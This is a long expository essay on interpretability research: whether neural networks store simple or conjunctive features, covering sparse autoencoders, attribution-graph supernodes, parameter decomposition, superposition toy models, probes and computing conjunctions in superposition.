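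This estimate favors composites because it gives every label the same length. A better code gives common latents shorter labels, and under that code adding a latent for a frequent conjunction doesn't always shorten the description. Ayonrinde and colleagues compare a dictionary that has A and B with one that has "A only", "B only" and "A and B". If A and B are each active on 10% of tokens, the first dictionary needs 0.94 bits per token by their formula. The second needs 0.95 bits if A and B are independent, and so coincide on 1% of tokens, but only 0.69 bits if they coincide on 8%. The two dictionaries break even when A and B coincide on about 2.5% of tokens, which is 2.5 times the rate expected by chance.

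This limits the number of composites. A collection of a million objects contains at most a million of the ten billion possible combinations. If an entry must be used 100 times to be worth adding, at most 10,000 full conjunctions can qualify. The sparsity penalty sets no such limit, since it favours an entry for "A and B" however rarely the two occur together.

Ayonrinde and colleagues also tried the idea on images of handwritten digits. They trained autoencoders of many sizes to the same reconstruction error and looked for the one with the shortest description. The narrow dictionaries with many active latents contained small fragments of digits, while the widest and sparsest ones contained something close to whole digits from the data. The dictionary with the shortest description contained pen strokes, which are composites of fragments but still recur in different digits. This gives some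 support to the view that the best unit lies between the smallest part and the largest whole.

However, description length has the same weakness as the economy argument for simple features, because a shorter summary doesn't show that the network treats the pair as a unit. The experiments on digits and names provide that kind of evidence, but they cover far fewer cases.

### Simple features plus products

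A compromise is to keep the dictionary simple and let the decoder add a correction when certain features occur together. Koromilas, Demou and colleagues (2026), in *PolySAE*, do this by adding products of latents to the usual sum:

x̂ = b + Σᵢ fᵢ dᵢ + λ₂ Σᵢⱼ fᵢ fⱼ dᵢⱼ + λ₃ Σᵢⱼₖ fᵢ fⱼ fₖ dᵢⱼₖ

The encoder is unchanged, so each latent is still computed from a single direction. The new terms play the role of ab in the XOR example. Setting λ₂ and λ₃ to zero gives an ordinary sparse autoencoder. A dictionary of 16,384 latents has about 134 million pairs, far too many to learn a separate direction for each, so the method builds all the pair directions from a small shared set, typically of 64. For GPT-2, this makes the autoencoder only about 3% larger.

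Koromilas and colleagues use the example of "Starbucks". An ordinary autoencoder needs either a separate latent for the company or a sum of "star" and "coffee", which would also describe a text that happens to mention both. Their autoencoder instead has a strong product term for the two latents. They compared it with ordinary autoencoders in twelve settings, covering four language models of up to about 2 billion parameters. Classifiers that had to recognise a topic, language or profession from one latent had F1 scores, a measure of accuracy, about 8 points higher on average with the new autoencoder. A language model also rated how well 70,000 of the learned pairs matched the concept that their two features suggest, and 12% scored above 0.9 out of 1.

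These results show that product terms can make the simple latents cleaner, but they are less convincing evidence that the products capture how the network combines features. Reconstruction error fell in only three of the twelve comparisons and rose in seven, although one would expect a decoder with the right interactions to fit better. In the steering experiment, Koromilas and colleagues pushed GPT-2's activations along the sum of two latents' ordinary directions. This made the target word more likely than it was without steering on 71% of the prompts, but the experiment didn't test the product's own direction. A product is also active whenever both of its factors are, so it can't by itself distinguish "Starbucks" from another token on which "star" and "coffee" are both active.

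The bilinear autoencoder of Dooms and Gauderis (2025) also uses products, but of neurons rather than latents, so its interactions are harder to relate to a list of simple features.

Ayonrinde and colleagues would object to product terms in general. They too require decomposability, which means that a reader can get the meaning of several features by adding up their separate explanations. A nonlinear decoder breaks this rule, because to know what "star" does, the reader must also know which other latents are active. How serious this is depends on the number of interactions. Among the 10,000 most active latents in the GPT-2 dictionary, Koromilas and colleagues found 292,361 pairs with a non-negligible interaction, out of about 50 million. Each latent therefore has about 58 partners on average, which a reader could look up but not remember.

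## The case for choosing the unit to suit the purpose

A third group of researchers thinks the dispute between simple and composite features has no single answer, because the right unit depends on what somebody wants to explain, predict or change. Having fifty-eight partners per latent, for example, makes a dictionary hard for a person to read entry by entry, but a program can still search it easily.

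Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, advise researchers to try dictionaries of several sizes and keep the one that suits the task. They call a set of units canonical if it is unique, complete and atomic, and their experiments with dictionaries of different sizes made them doubt that sparse autoencoders find such a set. They mention a large dictionary with latents for individual chemical elements that a smaller one lacked. A researcher studying whether a model distinguishes arsenic from antimony would need a dictionary like the larger one. The smaller one might be enough for separating chemistry from other subjects, and it leaves fewer latents to inspect.

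This is weaker than saying that no unit is privileged. Leask and colleagues are uncertain whether canonical units exist, and they encourage others to look for them with different methods. Showing that no unit is privileged would take an argument about the networks themselves, because a tool can fail to find units that exist.

One argument is that the same two features can be one unit for one output and two units for another, and that both are facts about the network. Suppose two features respond to Texas, with strengths f₁ and f₂. Each raises the score of the word "Austin" by its own strength, but only the first raises the score of "cowboy". The total f₁ + f₂ is enough to explain their effect on "Austin", so the pair can count as one unit. The total doesn't explain their effect on "cowboy", because strengths of 2 and 0 have a different effect from strengths of 0 and 2, though the total is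 the same.

Accuracy can't be the only standard for choosing how detailed an explanation should be. A defender of simple features could argue that the longer list is better because it handles both outputs. By that standard, the raw numbers in the activation would be better still, since they determine every output exactly, but nobody wants an explanation in those terms.

### Grouping features by hand

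Researchers who trace circuits already choose their units this way. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) introduced the method used in the study of addition in Claude 3.5 Haiku. The method produces an attribution graph for a single prompt. The nodes are mostly active features, and the links are their direct effects on each other and on the output. According to *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2026), such graphs contain thousands of nodes even for short prompts.

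To make attribution graphs readable, Lindsey and colleagues group related features by hand into "supernodes", such as one for Texas. When the model has to name the capital of the state that contains Dallas, the simplified graph has only a few units and runs from capitals and states through Texas to "Austin". The features in a supernode needn't all be active at once, as they would in a conjunction. They are grouped because they play similar roles in this graph, and another prompt might call for a different grouping.

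Grouping features by hand has risks. A researcher who expects the model to have a step for Texas may keep adding features to a group until it fits that expectation. A group can also hide what its members do. If one feature raises the score of "Austin" by 5 and another lowers it by 4, the group seems to have a weak effect even though both features have strong ones.

Grouping features by hand is also slow. The post *automated circuit interpretation via probe prompting* describes several days of annotating printed activations, followed by a set of rules that group features by their responses to a few prompts designed around particular concepts. *LLMs can annotate attribution graphs* (2026) gives descriptions of the features to a language model and lets it form the groups. These groups scored as well as human ones on automated measures of interpretability, and for 97 of 100 two-step questions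 about capitals they included a group for the intermediate step. Using a language model makes grouping faster and easier to repeat, but it doesn't make any one grouping correct, and a model that reads "Texas" in the descriptions could form the same group a person would expect to find.

### A dictionary built for one task

To choose the unit that suits a purpose, researchers need a way to measure which unit serves it best. *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2025) developed one for a sentence-completion task. GPT-2 Small reads a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a book to" and should continue with "Mary". Earlier research had found that the model detects the repeated name and excludes it. The paper therefore described every sentence by three attributes: the correct name, the repeated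 name and which of the two comes first.

They built a dictionary directly from these labels. The vector for "the correct name is Mary" is the average activation over sentences where that holds, minus the average over all sentences. With ā for the overall average, each activation is then approximately

a ≈ ā + u(correct name) + u(repeated name) + u(order)

In their 2024 preprint, Makelov and colleagues subtracted one vector and added another to change Mary to Anna inside the model. They counted an edit as successful if the model then predicted the same word as it did with the activation from a sentence that contained Anna. They reported over 80% agreement for such edits, although making no edit often scored nearly as well for the repeated name.

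Makelov and colleagues tested whether sparse autoencoders could achieve the same control without labels. They trained some on sentences from the task and others on general web text, and didn't require any latent to mean "Mary". For each edit, an algorithm chose which latents to remove and add to bring the activation closest to its target.

In the preprint, both kinds of autoencoder fell short of the labelled dictionary. Those trained on web text often needed changes to 32 or more latents, and did no better than autoencoders trained on the task with decoder directions frozen at their random starting values. The 2025 conference version reports better results for two newer designs, Gated and Top-K autoencoders, which were competitive with the labelled dictionary when an edit could change only two latents. But Makelov and colleagues trained these on the task's own sentences, so the result supports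 fitting a dictionary to its task more than using a general-purpose one.

They also consider a dictionary with one latent for every combination of the three attributes, which would need roughly 100,000 latents. It could represent each sentence with a single active latent, apart from variation that the attributes don't cover. It could also turn Mary into Anna by swapping that latent for another. The trouble is that the swap replaces the whole description, including the parts that should stay the same. To detect this, Makelov and colleagues measure an edit by the share of the reconstruction it removes:

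weight of latent i = fᵢ dᵢ · (â − b) / ‖â − b‖²

Here â is the reconstruction, b is the baseline, and the weights of all active latents sum to 1. If the three labelled vectors are perpendicular and equally long, replacing one removes a third of the reconstruction, whereas a replacement in the conjunctive dictionary always removes all of it. The conjunctive dictionary would be fine for predicting the next word but a poor choice for changing one attribute without affecting the others.

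A general training objective can also miss what matters for a task. In one part of the model, the correct name and the repeated name had about equally large effects on the output, but the autoencoders found many latents for the correct name and few for the repeated one. Makelov and colleagues attribute this to the vectors for the correct name being slightly longer. When they shrank those vectors, latents for the repeated name began to appear.

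### Sets of active latents

*Beyond a Bag of Features* (Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak, 2026) proposes a larger unit, the signature, which is the whole set of latents active on an input. A yellow shovel is still a shovel, so if latents stand for properties, the signature of "yellow shovel" should contain everything in the signature of "shovel", plus some latents for "yellow".

The first test used artificial activations, made by adding up known feature directions. It compared the signature for two features together with the union of their separate signatures, dividing the number of latents in both sets by the number in either. With wide enough autoencoders, the scores were mostly between 0.8 and 1. Signatures were also useful on real text. Among 30,000 snippets, those with similar signatures often shared a subject, such as political summits.

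The results were worse when Bolik and colleagues compared signatures with human judgement. They used lists of things that psychologists had sorted into categories, such as birds, and tested whether a model's similarities reproduced the sorting. A score of 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement. In Gemma 3 270M, a small model from Google, the best layer scored 0.47 with full activations and between 0.38 and 0.46 with signatures, depending on the autoencoder. The gap was wider in Llama 3.1 8B, where activations scored 0.43 and signatures 0.30, but in the larger Gemma models some signatures did slightly better than activations. Neither activations nor signatures gave much indication of which members of a category people find typical, for instance that a robin is a more typical bird than a penguin.

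The test with adjectives went against the proposal more clearly. Bolik and colleagues started from 200 sentences like "This is a shovel" and added up to five adjectives, always recording the latents on the noun itself. Between 20% and 60% of the original latents typically disappeared, and the share rose with the number of adjectives. In the middle layers, about 60% of the lost latents had been active earlier in the computation, so some of the loss reflects when the researchers looked. One suspected cause is that a specific latent replaces a general one, but autoencoders designed to reduce this problem showed much the same pattern. (A Top-K autoencoder can't pass the test at all, because it keeps the number of active latents fixed and has to switch one off to switch another on.)

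A signature therefore doesn't reliably list an object's properties the way "blue" and "square" do in the simple inventory. But the lost latents may not have had much to do with shovels. The activation at a noun also carries information about grammar and context, and a latent for "noun directly after *a*" should switch off when "yellow" comes in between. Changing the sentence without changing the object would help to show how much of the loss comes from such latents. The signature may still be a good unit for a search engine that looks for similar texts.

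### Features and the meanings of words

Philosophers have a related dispute about whether meaning is built from basic pieces. Holists think a word gets its meaning from its relations to other words. Grindrod finds this view reflected in language models, where a word's vector lies near the vectors of words with similar meanings, and its meaning depends on which neighbours it has. Interpretable features seem to conflict with this view. If the vector for "king" consists of "royal", "masculine" and "leader", the word's meaning may come from these parts and not from its neighbours.

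Grindrod answers that rebuilding something from pieces doesn't show that the pieces are parts of its meaning. Suppose somebody prints every English word on its own sheet of paper and cuts each sheet into ten columns. Many columns will be interchangeable, and every word could be rebuilt from a stock of them, but the individual columns have no meaning.

Features are better candidates for basic meanings than columns of ink because people can interpret them, so he also looks at some examples. For the word "growing" in the opening of *Moby-Dick*, which he picked as an unusually clean case, four latents of a small autoencoder are noticeably active. The strongest responds to "grow" and its other forms, so little of the meaning is left for the other three to supply. A random sample from a larger model includes latents for air conditioning systems and legal citations, which hardly look like the basic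 vocabulary of thought. And an autoencoder with tens of millions of latents has more latents than there are words, so nothing pushes it towards a short list of basic meanings. He concludes that features belong in the same network of similarities as words and are not more basic than it.

Grindrod's conclusion requires features to be countable. Between any two directions there is always a third, so if every direction were a feature, nobody could draw the network as separate nodes. Grindrod thinks most directions in between mean nothing. He wouldn't expect a meaningful feature halfway between "salt" and "air conditioning systems", for example. That seems right for this pair but less so for quantities. If a model arranges numbers along a helix, a point between 36 and 38 may well stand for 37. Strictly speaking, the argument needs features to be separate from each other, which is a stronger condition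 than countability, since the fractions are countable even though there is always another one between any two.

If Grindrod is right, no list of features is basic in terms of their content, but one could still be basic in terms of their vehicles. A later layer could respond to one particular direction and nothing around it, even if what the direction means depends on its neighbours.

### Units in the weights

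The proposals so far divide up what happens inside a network on particular inputs. One could instead divide up the weights, which stay the same for every input. Early in 2025 Dan Braun, Lucius Bushnaq and colleagues proposed attribution-based parameter decomposition, which writes the full list of weights θ as a sum of components:

θ = P₁ + P₂ + … + P_C

Any list of numbers can be written as a sum in infinitely many ways, so the method adds two more requirements. The network should need as few components as possible on each input, and each component should be as simple as possible. To estimate which components an input needs, the method uses gradients, which measure how much the output would change if a component changed slightly. A component is meant to be a piece of what the network does, such as a rule it applies, rather than something it represents.

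Later that year Bushnaq, Braun and Lee Sharkey introduced stochastic parameter decomposition, a version that replaces the gradient estimates. It splits each weight matrix into pieces of the form uvᵀ, which read the activation along one direction, v, and write the result along another, u. The method learns how much each piece matters for each input. During training it scales pieces down by random amounts, allowing larger cuts to those that seem to matter less, and checks that the output stays the same. Both papers tested their methods mainly on small networks with known mechanisms.

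Parameter decomposition has an advantage over an ordinary sparse autoencoder, because a piece counts as needed only if removing it affects the output. But the result still depends on the choice of inputs. Suppose a layer has one piece that reads "blue" and another that reads "square", along perpendicular directions v₁ and v₂ of length 1. The same matrix has a second decomposition:

u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ = ½(u₁ + u₂)(v₁ + v₂)ᵀ + ½(u₁ − u₂)(v₁ − v₂)ᵀ

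For a blue circle, the left-hand side needs one piece and the right-hand side needs two, so preferring fewer pieces favours separate units for "blue" and "square". Now suppose that every blue object is square, every square is blue, and both properties always have the same strength. The activation then lies along v₁ + v₂, so the last piece on the right is zero. The right-hand side now needs one piece and the left-hand side needs two, so the same preference favours the composite.

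So parameter decomposition mostly shifts the choice of unit to other decisions. Researchers still have to choose the inputs, how much error to allow, and how to weigh simplicity against the number of pieces. A mechanism that reads several directions or runs through several layers consists of more than one uvᵀ piece, so researchers also have to decide which pieces belong together, much as they do with supernodes.

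### What would make a description wrong?

One objection to letting the unit depend on the purpose is that no explanation of a network could then be wrong, because anyone whose explanation fails could say they had a different purpose. The usual reply is that the network still determines the answer to whichever question the purpose selects.

A description of a network consists of a rule, z = τ(x), that turns an activation x into the chosen units, and a function, y = g(z), that predicts the output from those units. Researchers can test the description by changing the activation so that the units take new values z′ and checking whether the output is g(z′). If it isn't, the description is wrong, whether the units are neurons, latents or supernodes.

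For example, if a group of features represents Texas in the question about Dallas, replacing it with a group for California should change the answer to "Sacramento". If the model still answered "Austin", the description would be wrong. Researchers can run this test without first settling what the smallest features are. Lindsey and colleagues check their graphs with such swaps, and *circuit-tracer*, a public software library, lets other researchers set features to any value and observe the output. The sentence-completion task could also show that a description was bad. Makelov and colleagues found that not every set of attributes approximated the activations well, and that autoencoders with frozen random directions did much worse at editing than trained ones.

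I think this reply answers the claim that anything goes, but only if the rule τ is reasonably simple. A rule that could carry out any computation might itself compute that the capital of Texas is Austin, and the description would then pass the test without revealing anything about the network.

Several descriptions can also pass the same tests. For pictures of one object, the simple and conjunctive inventories both pass if the colour and shape directions add up exactly to the conjunctive ones. A researcher could try to tell the two apart by creating an activation with a colour and no shape, since only the simple inventory gives a prediction for that case. But the network never produces such an activation from these pictures, so its response might not reveal much about how it normally works.

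The purpose also affects how much error is acceptable. Agreement on 80% of edits may be enough for a researcher who wants to know roughly how a model finds a name, but not for a safety audit. Researchers who choose their units by purpose should state the purpose and the acceptable error before they run the test. Otherwise, they can explain away any failure by saying the unit was meant for a different purpose.

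## What superposition implies about which features a network stores

How a network stores a blue square depends partly on how many dimensions it has. A network in superposition represents more features than it has dimensions, which limits how many features can be active at once. It can represent a blue square with two active features, "blue" and "square", or with a single "blue square" feature. Superposition favours such conjunctive features only under fairly narrow conditions, even though using them means fewer features are active at once.

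### Four codes for coloured shapes

Olah addresses the question using four codes that the neuroscientist Thorpe published in 1989. Suppose there are four colours and four shapes, making 16 objects, and each neuron is either on or off. In a linear readout, a later neuron takes a weighted sum of these neurons and compares it with a threshold. There are 65,536 possible sets of objects for a readout to pick out.

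| Code | Neurons | Features stored | Sets a linear readout can select |
|---|---|---|---|
| One neuron per object | 16 | conjunctive | 65,536 |
| Separate neurons for colours and shapes | 8 | simple | 6,902 |
| Dense | 4 | conjunctive | 1,882 |
| Mixed, with three neurons for colours and three for shapes | 6 | simple | 6,902 |

With one neuron per object, a readout can select any set of objects. Olah's example is a set that includes black circles and white triangles but not black triangles or white circles.

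A linear readout can't make that selection from separate colour and shape neurons, for the same reason that it can't compute XOR. It can still select any colour, any shape or any single object. For example, the activations of the "green" and "square" neurons sum to more than 1.5 only for green squares.

The dense code gives each of 16 objects its own binary pattern across four neurons. Olah interprets this code as storing whole objects, because nothing in it represents green. A readout can select any single object, but usually not all the objects of one colour. If the patterns are assigned at random, there is about a 5% chance that a readout can select the four green objects, because it can select only 88 of the 1,820 possible groups of four.

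In the mixed code, colours share one group of neurons and shapes share another. Green might be neurons A and B, and square might be D and E. The features are simple, but they correspond to directions instead of neurons. Three neurons are enough for four colours if the patterns are AB, AC, BC and none, and a readout loses nothing compared with the eight-neuron code. Packing the colours more tightly limits which ones a readout can select together. Five neurons with two active at a time can store ten colours, but no readout can select the colours AB and CD without also selecting AC or BD, since both pairs use the same four neurons.

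### Why free combination takes up space

A group of m on-off neurons has 2ᵐ patterns. If n features can combine freely, the network has to distinguish 2ⁿ combinations, so n can be at most m. If only one item is present at a time, the neurons can store up to 2ᵐ items, although recovering them takes a nonlinear step such as a threshold. Ten neurons can therefore hold ten freely combining features or 1,024 items that never combine. Olah concludes that composition and superposition compete for the same space of patterns.

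This is why he thinks the densest code must store whole combinations. If the network could switch four colours and four shapes on and off independently, it would need 256 patterns, but four neurons allow only 16. Whole objects fit because only one occurs at a time.

The argument is weaker, however, when each object has one colour and one shape, because colours and shapes then don't combine freely. Two neurons could store the four colours and two others the four shapes. This code is just as dense, yet a readout can select each colour and each shape. Density rules out free combination, but it forces a network to store whole objects only if they have no attributes that the code could use.

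Sparsity leaves even more room for simple features. Suppose a network has 1,000 features and at most ten are active at once. This allows about 2.7 × 10²³ combinations, far fewer than the 1.3 × 10³⁰ or so patterns that 100 on-off neurons can form. The neurons could therefore store all 1,000 features and still distinguish every combination that occurs. If any number of features could be active at once, there would be about 10³⁰¹ combinations, too many for 100 neurons to distinguish.

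Later layers also have to be able to read the features. In *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026) calculated how many dimensions this takes when at most k of n features are active. With nonlinear readouts, a number proportional to k log(n/k) is enough. With linear readouts and a small permitted error, a number proportional to k² log n is enough, and the true requirement is not much lower. A linear readout picks up a little interference from each active feature, so the directions have to be closer to perpendicular when more features are active.

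This result qualifies Olah's remark about nonlinearity, since linear readouts can recover exponentially many features if small errors are acceptable. It also shows that combining more features requires more dimensions. Doubling the number of active features roughly doubles the dimensions needed for nonlinear readouts and roughly quadruples those needed for linear ones.

In the earlier example of ten attributes with ten values each, there are 100 simple features with ten active at a time, so the formula for nonlinear readouts gives 10 ln(100/10), or about 23. There are ten billion full conjunctions with one active at a time, which gives ln(10¹⁰), also about 23. Neither list therefore needs fewer dimensions with nonlinear readouts. The linear formula gives 460 for the simple features and 23 for the conjunctions. This apparent advantage for conjunctions is uncertain because both formulas omit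 constant factors, and 100 perpendicular directions would hold the simple features with no interference.

### Sparse and correlated features in toy networks

Counting shows what could fit, but training might not find it. In the toy experiments of Elhage and colleagues, each feature was zero with a fixed probability and otherwise took a random value between 0 and 1. The network compressed the list of features x into a shorter list h = Wx and rebuilt it as

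x′ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

Training reduced the squared error, weighted by each feature's importance. Without the ReLU, the network never used superposition, no matter how sparse the features were. With n dimensions, it stored the n most important features and dropped the rest.

The smallest case has two features and one dimension. The network can use the dimension for only one feature, or it can store both in opposite directions, as +1 and −1. With opposite directions, it can recover either feature when the other is 0, but when both equal 1 they cancel and h is 0.

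The calculation is simple if the two features are on-off, independent and equally important, and each is active with probability p. Dropping one feature gives an average error of p(1 − p), because the network's best output for it is its average value. Storing both in opposite directions gives 2p², because both values are lost whenever both features are active. Superposition is therefore better when p is below 1/3. Elhage and colleagues found similarly abrupt switches when they varied sparsity and importance in trained networks.

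In this example, superposition lets the network represent the simple features but not their conjunction. If the features were "blue" and "square", the network could represent blue things and square things but not blue squares. This would be acceptable only if blue squares were rare.

Independent features are unrealistic, so Elhage and colleagues also trained networks on features that tend to occur together, such as fur, ears and eyes in pictures of animals. The features in a correlated set were either all active or all inactive, but their values varied independently. They also used anticorrelated sets, in which only one feature could be active at a time.

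When there was enough room, correlated features got perpendicular directions. This happened even in a larger network in superposition overall, where the features within each correlated set barely interfered. With less room, correlated features got neighbouring directions, so their interference mostly raised readings for features that were active anyway. With less room still, two correlated features a and b collapsed into the single direction (a + b)/√2. Anticorrelated features tended to get opposite directions, which does no harm if they are never active at the same time.

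In one experiment with three pairs of correlated features and two dimensions, the collapse happened gradually. When the features were very sparse, their six directions formed a hexagon with the members of each pair side by side. As the features became active more often, the two directions in each pair merged.

A network can merge two features and lose little information. If the pair is active on half of all inputs, the sum of the two values carries 80% of their variation and the difference carries only 20%. But if the network stores just the sum, later layers cannot recover which feature was stronger.

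This is the best case for composites in the toy experiments, because the simple features are missing and no better tool could recover them. But a merged direction isn't a conjunctive feature. If a occurs without b, the merged direction still responds, at half the strength it has when both are fully active, whereas a detector for "a and b" would give zero. The merged direction is closer to the "cat + car" mixture that Elhage and colleagues didn't want to count as a feature. If a network only ever saw blue squares, we would need to show it something like a blue circle to tell whether it had a merged direction or a conjunctive feature.

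### Correlations in real text

Elhage and colleagues left open how closely their toy networks resemble real ones. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025) reports that large language models show strong superposition and quantitatively match a toy model. The finding makes it more likely that the storage limits matter in practice, but it doesn't show which features the models store.

Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, used the same kind of network but took the correlations from real text. Their features were the 10,000 most common words in a collection of Wikipedia articles, excluding words such as "the". Each input recorded which of these words appeared in a stretch of 20 lines or paragraphs. The network had to compress this record, typically into 200 to 1,000 numbers, and then rebuild it.

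They found that interference can help. Suppose two words always occur together and share one direction, and each contributes 1/√2. The reading for each word is then ½ from itself plus ½ from the other, giving the correct value of 1. If one word occurred alone, both readings would be ½, but adding a negative constant and then applying ReLU could reduce or remove the false reading for the absent word.

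The results for the word "Beatles" were similar. The network explained more than half of the variation in whether the word and the band members' surnames appeared in ordinary text, but almost none when it received each word alone. The surrounding words improved the reconstruction for 81% of the passages containing "Beatles".

The toy experiments had suggested that correlated features share a direction only by becoming indistinguishable. Prieto and colleagues attribute this to how the earlier feature pairs were built, which left too much variation for the network to drop safely. Words in real text belong to larger groups with overlapping patterns, so a network can represent them in shared space and still tell them apart. For instance, a linear readout recovered the twelve months with 98% of the variation explained, although no month's direction was perpendicular to all the others.

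This kind of sharing was more common when the network had few dimensions for its features or when training penalised large weights, as language model training usually does. Giving every feature its own direction of length 1 makes the sum of the squared weights equal to the number of features. Sharing can bring that sum as low as the number of dimensions.

But directions were often not shared. In a network with 800 dimensions, a linear readout could recover the 522 most common words, while another 4,073 needed a nonlinear one. The network also had to rebuild a list of separate words, so the experiment couldn't show whether a network without that requirement would store words or combinations.

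Two directions can therefore overlap for different reasons. *Spectral Superposition* (Ivanov, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) calls the overlap incidental when unrelated features, such as "marine biology" and "abstract algebra", share space because they rarely occur together. It calls the overlap structural when the arrangement reflects a real relation, such as the order of the days of the week.

Training the same network several times can help separate these cases. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) did this ten times for each of several settings and compared how the networks arranged their classes. With 90 classes in 30 dimensions, the average correlation between arrangements was 0.17 when the inputs were uncorrelated and 0.80 when they were correlated across all classes. In the second case, treating all overlap as packing noise would discard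 something the networks had learned from the data.

### Separate parts when there is room for combinations

A more direct test uses a network with enough space for either kind of description. In *Transformers learn factored representations*, Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) trained small transformers, the type of network used for language models, on sequences produced by five hidden processes running in parallel. Each token was one of 432 numbers and encoded an output from each process, but the numbering did not indicate this.

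The network has to track the state of each process to predict the next token. Tracking one process takes two dimensions, so tracking all five separately takes ten. Tracking every combination of their states takes 3⁵ − 1 = 242 dimensions.

After training, 11 dimensions accounted for 95% of the variation in the activations. Shai and colleagues had calculated that this would take 10 dimensions if the network tracked the processes separately and 135 if it tracked their combinations. Networks with 480 dimensions gave similar results even though they had room for all 242 dimensions, so lack of space can't explain why the networks kept the processes separate.

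Shai and colleagues then replaced some of the tokens with random ones. An observer can't tell which tokens are genuine, so estimates of the five states become correlated, and tracking them separately loses information. The networks still compressed their activations to about ten dimensions within the first few hundred training steps. When the noise was high, the activations later expanded into more dimensions and the networks predicted better.

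This is good evidence that training can favour simple parts for reasons other than storage. The later expansion also fits the view that networks add information about combinations when the parts aren't enough. But the networks were small and the data was artificial. The data came from five separate processes, and most subjects people write about don't divide so cleanly.

### Noise over parts, or missing parts?

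Defenders of simple features interpret entangled activations as separable parts plus some noise. Overlapping directions alone don't refute this view. Garg and colleagues give the example of "cat" and "happy", whose directions can be far from perpendicular while a later layer still reads both perfectly. The readout for "cat" only has to be perpendicular to the direction for "happy", and the readout for "happy" to the direction for "cat". This can't work perfectly for every feature once there are more independent features than dimensions, but it can work approximately when few features are active at once.

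The claim is harder to defend for a word like "Beatles". The word has its own direction, but the network can hardly recover it from that direction without using related words. A list that described each feature in isolation would miss how the network represents "Beatles".

Defenders of composite features can point to the limit on free combination and to merged directions. The limit is a mathematical fact, but it allows "blue" and "square" to be separate features if few features are active at once. Merged directions are better evidence because they show that a network may lack the simple features a person would expect. But they don't establish that "blue square" has its own conjunctive feature. To show that, researchers would need to find a response to the pair that they couldn't predict from the responses to "blue" and "square".

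### Why a probe can't decide

A linear probe is not a reliable test of whether a network stores "red", because it would also succeed in the code with one neuron per object, which Olah doesn't think has a "red" feature. The table of selectable sets supports his view. A probe can pick out any of the 65,536 sets in this code, including arbitrary ones such as green circles, red stars and blue squares, so its success with "red" is no evidence that the network treats red objects as a group.

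The opposite mistake is just as easy to make with the code that has separate neurons for colours and shapes, because a probe can find "red square" even though no neuron stands for it.

A researcher can tell these two codes apart by leaving one object out of the probe's training data, as in a test of generalisation. If the researcher trains the probe for "red" on every object except red stars, it should still recognise red stars in the code with separate neurons for colour and shape. In the code with one neuron per object, this training gives the probe no information about the neuron for red stars.

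The researcher could also train a probe to select black circles and white triangles while rejecting black triangles and white circles. This works if the network has one neuron per object, but fails if it has separate neurons for color and shape. But a successful probe shows only that the information is available in that form, and later layers may never use it.

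## How networks compute conjunctions, and whether a readable conjunction is a used one

A single neuron can compute a conjunction of two on-off features a and b, because ReLU(a + b − 1) is 1 when both are on and 0 in the other three cases. A network could use one such neuron for each conjunction. But m features form m(m − 1)/2 pairs, so computing every pairwise conjunction of 1,000 features this way would take 499,500 neurons.

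In theory, a network needs far fewer neurons to compute conjunctions if pairs share them. If each conjunction needs almost no extra neurons, a probe may find "blue square" in a network that never uses it.

### Sharing neurons between pairs

*Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (Hänni, Mendel and colleagues, 2024) describes a single layer that makes the conjunctions of all pairs of features readable at once. The layer depends on sparsity, meaning that at most s of the m features are on for any input.

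Each neuron takes input from a random subset of the features, which includes each feature with probability p. Every input has weight 1 and every neuron has a bias of −1, so a neuron outputs the number of active features in its subset minus 1, or 0 if that is negative. The output is positive when at least two of these features are active, but it doesn't show which ones.

A later layer reads "blue and square" by averaging the outputs of the neurons whose subsets contain both features. About p²n of the n neurons do. For a blue square, each of these neurons outputs at least 1, so their average is also at least 1.

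The error comes from other active features. Suppose blue is on, square is off, and s − 1 other features are on. Each neuron in the blue-square group then outputs the number of those others it reads, so the average is about (s − 1)p when it should be 0. If blue and square are both on, the average is about 1 + (s − 2)p. If both are off, a neuron responds only if it reads at least two of the other active features, so the error is only about s(s − 1)p²/2.

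A smaller p reduces these errors, but it also leaves fewer neurons in each group, which makes the averages erratic. Hänni and colleagues set p = (log m)²/√n. Each group then has about (log m)⁴ neurons regardless of the layer's width, while p falls as the layer widens.

For example, with 1,000 features, three active at a time, 10,000 neurons and p = 0.1, each neuron reads about 100 features, and each pair of features shares about 100 neurons. The average reading for a pair is about 0.03 when neither feature is on, 0.2 when one is, and 1.1 when both are. A threshold of ½ would classify nearly every pair correctly, using about a fiftieth of the 499,500 neurons needed to give each pair its own.

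### How far to trust the figure of 100 neurons

The main result is stronger than this example and also covers features that are themselves in superposition. According to the abstract, the layer then needs about m^(2/3) neurons for m features, ignoring logarithmic factors. For 1,000 features, which form 499,500 pairs, the leading term is 100 neurons.

A rough calculation shows where the exponent comes from. Without the logarithms, p is 1/√n, so each neuron reads about m/√n features. When the features are in superposition, an absent feature still gives a false reading, typically about 1/√n in size and of either sign. These errors partly cancel because their signs are random, so their sum grows with the square root of their number and comes to about √m/n^(3/4). The sum is small only if n is well above m^(2/3).

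The logarithms can't be ignored at this size, though. With natural logarithms, (log 1000)² is about 48, so for 100 neurons the formula for p gives 4.8, which is too large to be a probability. It drops below 1 only above about 2,300 neurons.

For features that aren't in superposition, the paper's proof has the number of neurons, n, growing even more slowly, in proportion to (log m)⁸/ε², where ε is the permitted error. For 1,000 features, (log m)⁸ alone is about 5.2 million, ten times the number of neurons needed for one per pair. The proof probably overestimates how many neurons are needed, as the example with 10,000 neurons suggests, and is mainly about how n grows for very large m. The exponent of m isn't entirely settled either, because one of the paper's theorems gives √m where the abstract gives m^(2/3).

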